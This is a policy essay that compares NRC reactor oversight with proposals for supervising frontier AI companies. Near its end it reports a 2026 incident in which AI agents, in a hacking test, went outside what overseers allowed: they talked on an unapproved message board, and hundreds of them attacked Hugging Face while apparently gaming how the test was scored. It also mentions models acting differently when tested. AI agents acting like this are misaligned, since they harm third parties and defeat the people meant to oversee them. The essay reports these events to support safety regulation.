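Some AI rules could come early because they do not require anyone to predict what a model will do. OpenAI now says that companies should train frontier models without live internet access. It has also recommended keeping tamper-proof records of agents' actions, according to The Indian Express. An inspector could check both fairly easily. A rule limiting how often a model may deceive its users would be harder to write, because the measured rate depends on the test and the model may behave differently when it recognizes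 that it is being tested.

The regulator would also need to be able to change these rules quickly. A reactor's fuel tubes stay much the same for decades, so the NRC could keep its 1973 limits while it argued over new ones. A numerical limit for AI could be out of date within a year, and companies could still truthfully say they had met it.

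## Inspection and the power to stop operations

A reactor's first license lasts up to 40 years, so the NRC has to keep checking that the owner runs the plant as promised. It stations inspectors at every plant and can order an owner to shut a plant down. Neither power prevented a close call at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where acid ate a deep hole in the top of the reactor vessel while NRC inspectors worked on site. Several AI proposals would also put outsiders inside companies, but they differ widely on what those outsiders could see and who could act on what they found.

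### Inspectors who work at the plant

The AEC and the early NRC sent inspectors from regional offices to visit plants for a few days at a time. The NRC began stationing some inspectors at plants permanently in 1978. After the Three Mile Island accident, it put two at every plant, according to Longstreth and colleagues. Two at each of today's 54 sites would be 108 inspectors.

These resident inspectors are NRC employees with offices at the plant. On a typical morning, a resident visits the control room, checks which equipment is out of service, reads the problems that workers reported overnight and sits in on the managers' planning meeting. Residents spend the rest of the week mostly on inspections that follow an NRC schedule. A resident might watch a test of an emergency generator, or follow a pipe through the building to check that every valve is in the right position. Two people can check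 only a small sample of a plant's equipment, so they try to pick what matters most. Specialists from the regional office visit to cover subjects such as fire protection and radiation.

NRC rules give resident inspectors the same immediate access to the plant as its own employees, subject to the usual security and radiation precautions. The owner must provide an office and may not warn staff that an inspector is coming. Workers can take a safety concern straight to a resident inspector, and the owner may not punish them for it.

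An inspector who spends years at one plant may start to see its problems as the managers do. The NRC therefore limits a resident to seven years at a site, although each new resident needs time to learn what is normal there. It also bars inspectors from owning shares in the companies it regulates.

Resident inspectors cannot order a shutdown. They raise a problem with the operators and call their own managers, who can take it to the officials with power to issue an order. Most safety shutdowns need no order, however, because each license includes technical specifications that set the conditions under which the reactor must shut down. If one of two emergency generators fails, for example, the owner may have three days to repair it before shutting down. Because the owner agreed to that limit in advance, nobody has to argue about the cost of stopping when equipment fails.

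### Grading problems by color

The NRC took a long time to find a consistent way to judge what its inspectors reported. It issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. In 1982 it hired a team of social scientists to study its management, and they found that staff judged plants subjectively and without adequate training. The NRC's old rating system scored each plant in a few broad categories, which left a lot of room for opinion.

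Plant owners thought the inspectors had too much power, and the 1994 Towers Perrin survey supported them. The NRC then discovered that the Millstone plant in Connecticut had been refueling in ways its license did not allow, and responded by enforcing every rule strictly. In 1997, the NRC's inspector general complained that this drew attention to matters with little effect on safety.

At a hearing in July 1998, Senator Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget. At the same hearing, Joe Colvin, the head of the industry's trade group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, asked for objective standards and more freedom in how owners met them. The NRC's chair, Shirley Jackson, replied that the agency was already working on such a system. The NRC tried the new approach at eight reactors and introduced it at every reactor in 2000 as the Reactor Oversight Process.

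The process draws on two kinds of evidence. Owners report performance indicators every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. More than three of these in 7,000 hours of operation, or about ten months of running, gets a plant extra attention. Inspectors supply the other kind, called findings, which are cases where the owner fell short of a requirement or standard it should have met. The NRC then estimates how much each finding raised the plant's core damage frequency and gives it a color:

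| Color | Added core damage frequency per reactor-year | Usual response to a single finding |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | The owner fixes the problem and routine inspections continue |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Inspectors check that the owner found and fixed the cause |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A larger inspection looks for the same cause elsewhere in the plant |
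| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | A team examines how the whole plant manages safety, and senior officials consider an order |

Several white findings in the same area can lead to the same NRC response as one yellow finding. Some problems, such as a weakness in emergency planning, do not change the chance of core damage, so the NRC has separate criteria for them.

The imaginary plant described earlier, whose two backup systems depended on the same water supply, shows how the grading works. The shared supply raised its core damage frequency from 0.00002 to 0.000118 a year, an increase of 0.000098. Suppose the owner created this weakness by mistake. The grade depends on how long it lasted:

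- **A full year:** 0.000098, which is yellow and only just short of red.
- **One month:** 0.000098 ÷ 12 = 0.0000082, which is white.
- **Three days:** 0.000098 × 3/365 = 0.0000008, which is green.

This rewards owners for finding their mistakes quickly. It also gives them a reason to dispute the calculation, because a modest change in one failure rate can move a finding into a lower color. Owners can present their own analysis to the NRC at a meeting before it decides.

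Longstreth and colleagues note that the Nuclear Energy Institute was still praising the system's "openness, predictability and objectivity" 25 years later. But the NRC can only grade problems that somebody has found, so a plant with an undiscovered defect gets the same routine inspections as a plant without one.

### Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant on Lake Erie had this kind of undiscovered defect. The water in its reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the steel lid of the reactor vessel and guide the control rods into the core. If a nozzle cracks, water can leak onto the lid and evaporate, leaving acid that corrodes the steel.

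In 2001 workers at another plant, Oconee in South Carolina, found cracks running around some of its nozzles. A nozzle that cracked all the way around could shoot out of the lid and let cooling water escape through the hole. That August the NRC asked plant owners about their nozzles, and it wanted owners of the plants most likely to have cracks to inspect the nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, asked to wait until it shut the plant down for refueling at the end of March 2002.

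In November 2001, NRC staff drafted an order that would have shut down the Davis-Besse reactor by December 31. The NRC never issued it, and instead accepted FirstEnergy's offer to shut the reactor down on February 16, 2002.

In early March, workers repairing a nozzle found a cavity beside it in the reactor's lid. Acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold in water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. If the lining had burst, the plant would have had to rely on its emergency cooling to prevent a meltdown.

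Warning signs had appeared for years. Photographs from the spring of 2000 showed rust-colored deposits on the lid. Rust also clogged filters inside the containment building so quickly that workers sometimes had to replace them every few days. NRC inspectors knew of several of these signs but did not connect them. The lid was also hard to see because it sits under insulation inside the containment building. The NRC considered Davis-Besse a well-run plant at the time and gave it only routine inspections.

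The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that the wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision, and that staff had in effect demanded absolute proof of a safety problem before acting. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected this account and said the decision had been made on safety grounds.

Meserve's position has some merit. Nobody at the NRC knew about the cavity in November 2001. The staff were weighing a possible crack, and they accepted a 47-day delay. A regulator that closed a plant over every unproven concern would soon lose the support of Congress, as the NRC nearly did in 1998.

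The demand for proof was still a bad rule. Davis-Besse's license already prohibited any leak through the reactor vessel, so a confirmed leak would have forced the plant to stop, but nobody could confirm one without first stopping the plant to look closely at the lid. The NRC could have put the burden on FirstEnergy, as it does when a company applies for a license, and required it to stop the plant unless it could show that the nozzles were sound.

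FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC about how thoroughly it had inspected the lid. The NRC gave the plant a red finding and kept it closed until March 2004. In 2005 it fined the company $5.45 million, the agency's largest fine up to then. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay another $28 million to avoid criminal prosecution. The NRC also ordered owners of similar plants to inspect their lids on a fixed schedule, so that the timing of inspections would depend less on negotiation.

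### Plans for less inspection

The government is trying to make the Reactor Oversight Process lighter. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to look for improvements to its inspections, and the staff submitted their ideas in June 2025. Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, went further and required a less burdensome process. On July 1, 2026, the NRC proposed a set of rule changes called "Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices," which it described as the most comprehensive modernization of reactor licensing in decades. Its budget request for fiscal 2027 would also cut the staff for operating reactors by 104, or about 8 percent.

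Some cuts to inspection would be reasonable. Plants run far more reliably than they did in the 1980s, and an inspection that has found only minor paperwork errors for twenty years may not be worth repeating as often. An owner's good ratings are a weaker reason to cut, since Davis-Besse had good ratings too. The NRC would lose more by cutting the hours that resident inspectors spend looking around on their own, because those hours are its best chance of noticing a problem that nobody thought to schedule an inspection for.

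### Evaluators inside AI companies

Until recently, outside testers usually got access to an AI model only when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Much of the danger also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which testing a finished model does not show.

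On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and pledged that Anthropic would host independent evaluators and give them access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The pledge resembles the NRC's rule for resident inspectors, which also bases their access on what employees have.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned at the end of that month that the promise could have little effect if companies restricted what evaluators see, gave them too few resources, or ignored their findings when making decisions. It proposed that evaluators try to prove or disprove each of a company's specific safety claims and publish the results.

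OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. According to thezvi, a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Besides the claims about training and detection discussed above, the team will check whether strong tests can provoke a model into working against its developer, and whether any model has tried to do so during internal use. The team will get access to unreleased models, training data, monitoring records and computing power for its own experiments.

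That is much more access than outsiders had before, but much less than an employee has. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can talk freely only with staff OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

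The rule about conversations is the biggest departure from the nuclear model. A plant worker can tell a resident inspector about a problem because the managers will not be in the room. An OpenAI employee with a similar concern would have to let the company know, which would discourage the people an evaluator most needs to hear from.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the research teams. It also reports that METR's assessment will be narrower than one METR proposed in October. Mother Jones is not neutral, because its parent organization is suing OpenAI, but it draws these points from the published terms.

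OpenAI gives up some control over the results. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from a report, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo has its own independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. These terms make it hard for OpenAI to hide a bad result, though Apollo cannot make the company act on one.

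Access also helps only if evaluators can analyze what they find. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and spent six days on site in total. They had so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis, though they considered the agents' judgment much worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. NRC inspectors had years at Davis-Besse and still missed the pattern, so a small team on a short visit should be cautious about claiming to have ruled problems out.

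### Examiners who work for the government

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal from November 2026, would have federal examiners replace evaluators chosen by AI companies. It is modeled on the oversight of nuclear plants and large banks, and also cites the Pentagon's practice of stationing its own staff inside weapons factories. A team of examiners would work at each company building the most advanced models, with full access to its facilities and models, and would review safeguards during development.

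The examiners would use a common scale of hazards. Federal standards experts, the national laboratories, and the security and health agencies would define levels of danger for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and publish them within six months along with the safeguards required at each level. An examiner could then find that a company had not met a requirement, whereas the evaluators at OpenAI are testing claims that they agreed on with the company.

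Employing evaluators in government would also ease companies' concerns about trade secrets. A company can reasonably worry about an evaluator who will work at a competitor next month. Federal employees can go to prison for disclosing trade secrets, so a company has less reason to limit what they see.

The framework has two gaps. It does not say that examiners, or anyone they report to, could stop a company's work. It also limits examiners to national security and excludes business decisions. That restriction would calm fears of political interference, but safety problems often start as business decisions. FirstEnergy's choice to delay an inspection until its next refueling was such a decision, and an AI company's choice to shorten testing before a launch would be another.

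The SAFE AI Act, which also relies on government evaluators, fills the first gap by letting the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt work.

### Auditors in California and at the White House

California has chosen to rely on private auditors and regulate them. Random Lengths News describes two laws from 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess the safety of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to implement both faster and asked a panel of four experts what else the state should do. The panel includes Rob Reich of Stanford and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official.

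The panel's report, released on November 18, recommends ways to stop companies from seeking out friendly auditors. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists its main recommendations. The state would license auditors and could revoke the license of one that lost its independence or lacked skill. The state would also consider assigning auditors to companies. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies to keep getting work.

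Having the state assign auditors would deal with that pressure. A utility pays for its NRC inspectors through fees but does not choose them. The state could also move auditors between companies every few years, as the NRC moves its resident inspectors. But there are only about five frontier companies, so there would be few places to send auditors, and each move would send someone who knows one company's secrets to a competitor.

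The federal version is weaker. President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on September 29 that calls for internal controls and an outside auditor. No court can enforce it, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police." Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) has told frontier developers to hire their auditors by December 31.

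OpenAI says that its four November agreements fulfill its commitments under the accord, which thezvi considers plausible. If so, a company can satisfy the White House with auditors it chose itself and whose access it limits. The deadline may still be useful, because a company without any outside auditor would have to find one. The main designs compare with resident inspectors as follows:

| | Who employs them | What they can see | Whom they tell | Who can halt work |
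|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC resident inspectors | The government | Whatever plant employees can | The NRC | The NRC |
| Apollo's team at OpenAI | Apollo | Material and staff that OpenAI approves | The public, with redactions | OpenAI |
| Examiners in the November framework | The government | All facilities and models | The government | Not specified |
| SAFE AI Act evaluators | The government | Models before internal use | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Secretary |
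| Auditors in the California proposals | Private firms with a state license | Models in training, development and use | Not specified | State officials |
| White House accord auditors | Firms the company hires | No legal right of access | No legal duty | The company |

### Who could order a halt

The NRC can order an owner to change how it runs a plant, or suspend or revoke the license. If public safety requires it, the order takes effect at once. The owner can then ask for a hearing, and later go to court, but the order stays in force in the meantime unless the owner wins an early challenge. The NRC used this power in 1987 to close the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty.

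The AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. According to Broadband Breakfast, the department would have 90 days after the bill became law to write rules requiring companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. It could order a slowdown or a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. However, companies would have 15 days to report an incident, so the department might not learn about an emergency until two weeks after it happened.

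A company that defied an emergency order would pay up to $20 million a day. That would ruin a small company, but the owner of a system that earned more than $7.3 billion a year, or $20 million a day, could afford to keep running it while fighting the order. A reactor owner that defied an order could lose its license, which is a much stronger threat than a fine.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk." Companies that refused could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A rich company would find it harder to treat criminal penalties as a business expense than civil ones.

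Newsom's panel would let California officials order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Companies would also have to show in advance that they could shut a model down. L.A. Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) notes that the 85-page report discusses whether such a "kill switch" is feasible. Waiting for a refusal defers to the company's knowledge of its own system, but it would not have helped at Davis-Besse, where FirstEnergy said it had no evidence of a leak and never refused to fix one.

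Anthropic's draft bill sets the highest threshold for stopping a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and the bill would bar every other federal agency from suspending one.

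The draft would require outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department to review each company regularly and report any imminent risk to the government within 72 hours. AI companies could not keep the most serious findings from the government, much as nuclear plant owners cannot keep an inspector's findings from the NRC.

Requiring a judge to approve a shutdown has advantages. The President can probably now dismiss the head of any agency that regulates AI, and could press that agency to shut down a company he disliked, but he cannot dismiss a federal judge. A judge would also have made the government state its reasons for the June export controls on Anthropic's models.

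The requirement would also repeat the mistake at Davis-Besse, where NRC staff could have issued their order without anyone's permission but held back because they could not prove the danger. Lawyers who had to persuade a judge that more than 50 people would soon be hurt would hold back more often, especially when the company had most of the evidence. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, so delay is a smaller problem than the level of proof required.

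Congress could compromise by letting the Commerce Department halt a model immediately for a few days and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer. The government would have to show a serious unanswered question to get the extension, and the company would have to answer it. Amodei may be open to something stronger than his company's draft, since his November proposals would let the government block unsafe models. Common Dreams reports that the proposals would also legally require embedded evaluators.

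Even a well-designed emergency power would be hard to use, because an official would have to order an expensive shutdown to prevent a disaster that might not happen. Nuclear licenses avoid much of this difficulty with technical specifications that state in advance when a reactor must shut down. An AI license could similarly require a company to pause a training run if the monitoring system failed for more than an hour, if someone disabled a safeguard without approval, or if a model reached a network it was supposed to be cut off from. An on-site evaluator could check any of these conditions in an afternoon, without having to convince anyone that a catastrophe was near.

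## Learning from accidents and near misses

Inspectors see only a small part of any plant, so the NRC also relies on owners to report what goes wrong. A valve that sticks at one plant may soon stick at several others. In the 1970s the NRC collected far more of these reports than it could study, and it failed to act on one that might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. AI companies had several serious incidents in 2026, and probably no law required a report of the best-known one.

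### The Browns Ferry fire

The 1975 fire at Browns Ferry came close to damaging a reactor core. It damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Fire Protection for Nuclear Power Plants*. One reactor lost all of its emergency core cooling systems. *Fire When Not Ready* (Lochbaum, 2015) reports that the water in that reactor fell from its usual 15 feet above the core to about 18 inches. Workers used pumps that were not part of the plant's safety equipment to keep the core under water.

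A year and a day before the fire, AEC inspectors recorded that the plant's cables fell short of what its owner had promised and of good industry practice, but nobody corrected the problem.

The AEC had also rejected good advice on fighting fires. By the late 1960s, fire experts preferred water even around electrical equipment, and insurers recommended it for nuclear plants. The AEC feared that water would short-circuit backup safety systems, so it encouraged carbon dioxide extinguishers instead. Firefighters at Browns Ferry put the fire out only after they switched to water. The NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013) blames regulators for thinking nuclear power was too special to learn from other industries. AI regulators could make the same mistake by ignoring what computer security experts already know about isolating dangerous software.

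The NRC took more than five years to turn the lessons of the Browns Ferry fire into a binding rule. The NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975* dates the agency's first recommendations to February 1976, its guidelines for new plants to that May, and its guidelines for older plants to February 1977. The final rule came out in November 1980. It required owners to show that a fire in any one area would leave at least one working set of equipment to cool the core. They could do this by keeping the cables for the main and backup systems at least 20 feet apart, or by wrapping one set in fire-resistant material.

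Many plants then had trouble complying. The 20-foot gap was impractical at some of them (Kearney 2015), and many of the wraps did not work. In one test, a wrap that should have lasted an hour failed in less than ten minutes. Some owners instead planned to send workers to operate the equipment by hand if a fire burned both sets of cables. One plant reportedly relied on nearly 300 of these manual actions without the NRC's approval. In 2004 the NRC offered a second set of rules, which let owners use risk calculations and made manual actions easier to justify.

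Lochbaum, writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, counted about a third of American reactors, including those at Browns Ferry, as complying with neither set of rules in 2015. These reactors still had fire protection, and their owners used stopgaps such as patrols, so the reactors were safer than in 1975. But the NRC had found it much easier to write a new rule than to get existing plants to follow it.

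### How the Three Mile Island accident happened

The accident at Three Mile Island on March 28, 1979 began with a common fault, which the plant should have handled easily. It got worse in this order:

1. At about 4 a.m., the pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically.
2. Pressure rose in the water around the core. A relief valve opened to let some of it out, as it should have.
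3. The pressure fell, but the valve stuck open and cooling water kept escaping. A light in the control room showed only that the power holding the valve open had gone off, so the operators thought it had closed.
4. Emergency pumps started adding water. The operators checked the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the system's pressure. It looked dangerously full, because steam forming elsewhere was pushing water into it. They cut back the emergency flow.
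5. The large pumps that circulated water through the core began to shake, because the water now contained so much steam. The operators turned them off.
6. The water level fell below the top of the core, which overheated and partly melted. The operators closed a backup valve and stopped the leak 2 hours and 22 minutes after it began.

In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons escaped, more than a third of the water in the cooling system. No instrument measured the water level over the core, because the designers had assumed the reactor vessel would always be full. If the operators had left the emergency pumps running, the core would almost certainly have survived.

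The containment building held, and only a little radioactive material got out. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that the 2 million people living nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray. The highest possible dose at the edge of the site was below 100 millirem, less than a year's natural radiation in the area. Studies by the NRC, other agencies and several universities found negligible effects on people's health.

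### The warning that never reached the operators

Almost the same accident had started at Davis-Besse on September 24, 1977. A relief valve stuck open because a relay was missing from its controls. As the pressurizer filled, the operators shut off the emergency pumps. But the reactor was running at low power, and they noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. The plant suffered no serious damage.

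Babcock & Wilcox had designed both reactors. On November 1, 1977, one of its engineers, Joe Kelly, suggested in a memo that the company warn its customers about what the operators had done. The department that wrote instructions for operators dismissed the idea. Devanney recounts in *A Little Background* that one of the department's staff replied sarcastically that the operators had done the right thing, since everything had turned out fine.

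Bert Dunn, who ran emergency cooling analysis at the company, tried again. *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* (Dunn, 1978) described a "serious concern" that operators would turn off the emergency pumps too early during a small leak. Dunn wanted them to keep the pumps at full flow until they could be sure the core had enough water. Managers worried that his change might cause a different problem and passed the question to another department. Nobody had settled it by March 1979, and the operators at Three Mile Island never received his warning.

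The NRC missed the same chance. Davis-Besse's owner reported the event in October 1977, and the NRC studied it, but not thoroughly. One of the agency's own inspectors, James Creswell, spent more than a year trying to get his superiors to look into problems at the plant. He finally met two of the commissioners six days before the accident at Three Mile Island. A similar valve failure had occurred in 1974 at the Beznau plant in Switzerland, but the NRC learned of it only after the Three Mile Island accident.

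*Proposed Streamlining and Consolidation of AEOD Functions and Responsibilities* (Callan 1998) explains why the agency was so bad at learning from accidents and near misses. According to Callan, who then managed the NRC's staff, the agency received an enormous number of reports and had no system for evaluating them. Reporting requirements differed from plant to plant and did not separate serious events from trivial ones. The AEC had set up an office in 1972 to study the reports, but NRC staff later admitted that it had never been fully staffed, and the agency dismantled it in 1975.

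Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) criticized the NRC for this in January 1979. In February the commissioners asked for a briefing, and the accident happened before they got it. The GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review of eight investigations, found that the NRC had long known about many of the weaknesses behind the accident but had not considered most of them important.

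People can easily mistake a near miss for a success. The sarcastic reply to Kelly was wrong, but it had some logic, because the plant and its equipment had survived. Someone had to ask what would have happened at full power, or if the operators had noticed the valve an hour later. Dunn did ask, but he had no authority over the people who wrote the instructions.

### What the Kemeny Commission found

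President Carter's commission, led by John Kemeny, reported in October 1979 after about six months. It agreed that the operators had turned a minor fault into a serious accident, but it put much of the blame on the people who had trained them, written their procedures and designed their control room, where more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The NRC and the industry had concentrated on large pipe breaks and paid too little attention to small leaks, which happen more often and give operators more time to make mistakes.

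The commission thought the deeper problem was a belief that nuclear plants were already safe enough. It doubted that more rules would fix this, and warned that a huge body of regulations could distract people from safety. It criticized the NRC's attitudes and organization more than gaps in its requirements.

The NRC nevertheless added many requirements, and most of them matched specific failures in the accident:

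| What went wrong | What changed |
|---|---|
| Operators had little practice with small leaks | More training on simulators, and an adviser with engineering training on each shift |
| Operators had to work out which accident they faced before they could find the right procedure | New procedures based on symptoms, such as falling pressure |
| The control room light did not show the valve's true position | Direct signals of valve position, and instruments to warn that the water is close to boiling |
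| Officials gave confusing advice about evacuation | Emergency plans that plants, states and local governments practice together |
| The NRC learned too little from earlier events | A separate office to study operating data |

The NRC could insist on these changes partly because utilities with nearly finished plants badly wanted operating licenses, and the agency issued no new ones until February 1980. The industry also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to run its own plant inspections. In a 1981 survey that Longstreth and colleagues describe, plant operators complained that the stream of new orders and reporting duties was distracting them from running their plants safely, almost exactly as the Kemeny Commission had warned.

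The commissioners approved the new data office in July 1979, and an interim version opened that October, according to the NRC's *Analysis and Dissemination of Operating Experience*. The office was separate from the staff who licensed and inspected plants. Its first director was Carlyle Michelson, an engineer who had warned before the accident that a pressurizer gauge could mislead operators during a small leak.

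The office lasted about twenty years. In 1998 Callan proposed dividing its work among other parts of the agency, which would save about 10 full-time positions, and by November 1999 the NRC had dissolved the office. After workers found the hole in the Davis-Besse reactor's lid in 2002, an NRC task force concluded that the agency had again failed to follow up on what earlier events had shown. Closing the office was at most part of the reason, because the NRC had known since the 1980s that leaking boric acid could corrode steel. But Congress should expect that after a few years without a serious accident, closing any similar office for AI will look like an easy way to save money.

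### How the NRC handles reports now

A plant owner now has to telephone the NRC's operations center, which is staffed day and night, about certain events. For many of them it must also send a written report. The deadlines date mostly from a revision in 2000, and the NRC's current rewriting of its rules could change them:

| Deadline | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The owner declares an emergency |
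| 4 hours | The license forces the plant to shut down, or the emergency cooling system pumps water into the reactor |
| 8 hours | Workers find a seriously weakened safety barrier, or a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working |
| 60 days | A written report on what happened, why, and how the owner will prevent it from happening again |

The most useful reporting rule for catching near misses requires plant owners to report a fault that "could have" disabled a safety system, even if nobody needed the system while the fault existed. The NRC publishes the reports, so engineers at other plants can check for the same fault.

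The agency also scores the more serious events as precursors, meaning events that would have become accidents if one or two more things had gone wrong. It started this program in 1979, after Harold Lewis's review group recommended it. The first study reviewed a decade of reports. Its entry for the 1977 event at Davis-Besse includes a diagram of how the stuck valve could have led to severe core damage. One path required only that the operators leave the backup valve open, as the operators at Three Mile Island later did for more than two hours.

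To score an event, an analyst takes everything that failed as given, then calculates the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. The NRC counts the event as a precursor if that chance is at least 1 in a million. If the chance is at least 1 in 1,000, the NRC calls the event a "significant" precursor and reports it to Congress.

Suppose the imaginary plant described earlier, whose two backup cooling systems share a water supply, loses its normal cooling. The first backup fails but the second works, so the core doesn't melt and the plant is soon running again. Once the first backup had failed, though, the second had an 11.8 percent chance of failing too. That probability is the event's score, and it is more than 100 times the threshold for a significant precursor. With separate water supplies, the event would have scored 2 percent, which is still a very close call.

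This scoring makes it harder to dismiss an event just because it ended well. But it requires knowing how often the remaining safeguards fail, and AI companies mostly lack that data. An AI regulator could start more simply by recording how many safeguards failed in each incident and how many were left.

### Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside electricity to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami flooded its emergency power supplies. The plant's batteries were meant to last up to eight hours, but restoring power took nine days, and fuel in three reactors melted. Several American plants had reactors of the same type.

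An NRC task force made 12 broad recommendations that July, and the commission issued its first orders in March 2012, one year after the accident. It accepted some proposals and refused others:

| Proposal | Decision |
|---|---|
| Keep portable pumps and generators ready in case a disaster disables a plant's own equipment | Ordered in 2012 |
| Install better water gauges in the pools that hold used fuel | Ordered in 2012 |
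| Improve the vents on containment buildings like Fukushima's | Ordered in 2012 and strengthened in 2013 |
| Put filters on those vents to trap radioactive material | Not required in 2013, dropped in 2015 |
| Move used fuel out of crowded pools sooner | Declined in 2014 |
| Require all plants to protect the portable equipment against newly estimated floods and earthquakes | Removed from the final rule in 2019, by three votes to two |

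The commissioners judged the portable equipment necessary for adequate protection, so they could order it regardless of cost. Most of the proposals they rejected had to pass a cost-benefit test. The staff recommended the filters as an extra layer of protection, although their own calculations did not show enough benefit to justify the cost. Such calculations multiply the damage from an accident by its probability, so the estimated benefit of preventing a very rare accident is usually small.

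The NRC still responded much better to the Fukushima accident than it had to the Beznau event. It acted quickly on an accident in another country instead of waiting for one at home. It could do so because the law already let it order changes at American plants, and because television viewers around the world had watched the reactor buildings explode.

### Who should investigate

The NRC investigates most reactor accidents itself. For serious ones, it assembles a team of staff who had no part in licensing or inspecting the plant. They know the technology and can start within hours, and the NRC can turn their findings into requirements. But they work for an agency that may have helped cause the accident. After the 2002 discovery at Davis-Besse, the NRC's inspector general and its chairman disagreed about whether the agency had put the owner's costs ahead of safety.

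A presidential commission can judge the regulator more freely. Kemeny's group could compel witnesses to testify, and it criticized the NRC far more harshly than the agency was likely to criticize itself. The NRC also hired an outside lawyer, Mitchell Rogovin, to lead a second inquiry. But Kemeny's commission dissolved after it reported, so it could not press the NRC to follow its advice. A President also has little reason to appoint a commission for a near miss that few people have heard of.

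The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a permanent agency that investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, but it cannot write safety rules or fine anyone. It sends recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration, which must reply within 90 days and explain any refusal. Manufacturers and airlines help gather facts, but the board alone determines the cause, and people suing for damages cannot use its report as evidence. These limits make companies more willing to cooperate. In the 1980s, Brookhaven National Laboratory interviewed more than 40 people in nuclear power, aviation and the public sector for an NRC study of an independent safety organization, but the NRC kept its investigations in-house.

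A permanent board would suit AI better than an occasional commission, since there were enough incidents in 2026 to give one steady work. It would need the power to demand companies' records and the expertise to interpret them. It would also give the public an independent account of what a regulator had missed, which the regulator itself is poorly placed to provide.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on July 11–13, 2026, during an internal test of a model's ability to hack. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. OpenAI did not find until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, and it disclosed this the next day. According to METR's August report, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR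 concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the test would be scored.

The victim therefore announced the incident before the company responsible knew it was involved. OpenAI investigated itself and invited outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research to examine what had happened. No government body had a clear duty to investigate or the power to make OpenAI hand over its records for a safety inquiry.

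The breach looks very serious as a precursor, even though nobody died. The barriers between the agents failed, as did the barrier between the test and the outside world. OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the attack in time to stop it. The last safeguard was Hugging Face's security team, which was not part of OpenAI's safety plan.

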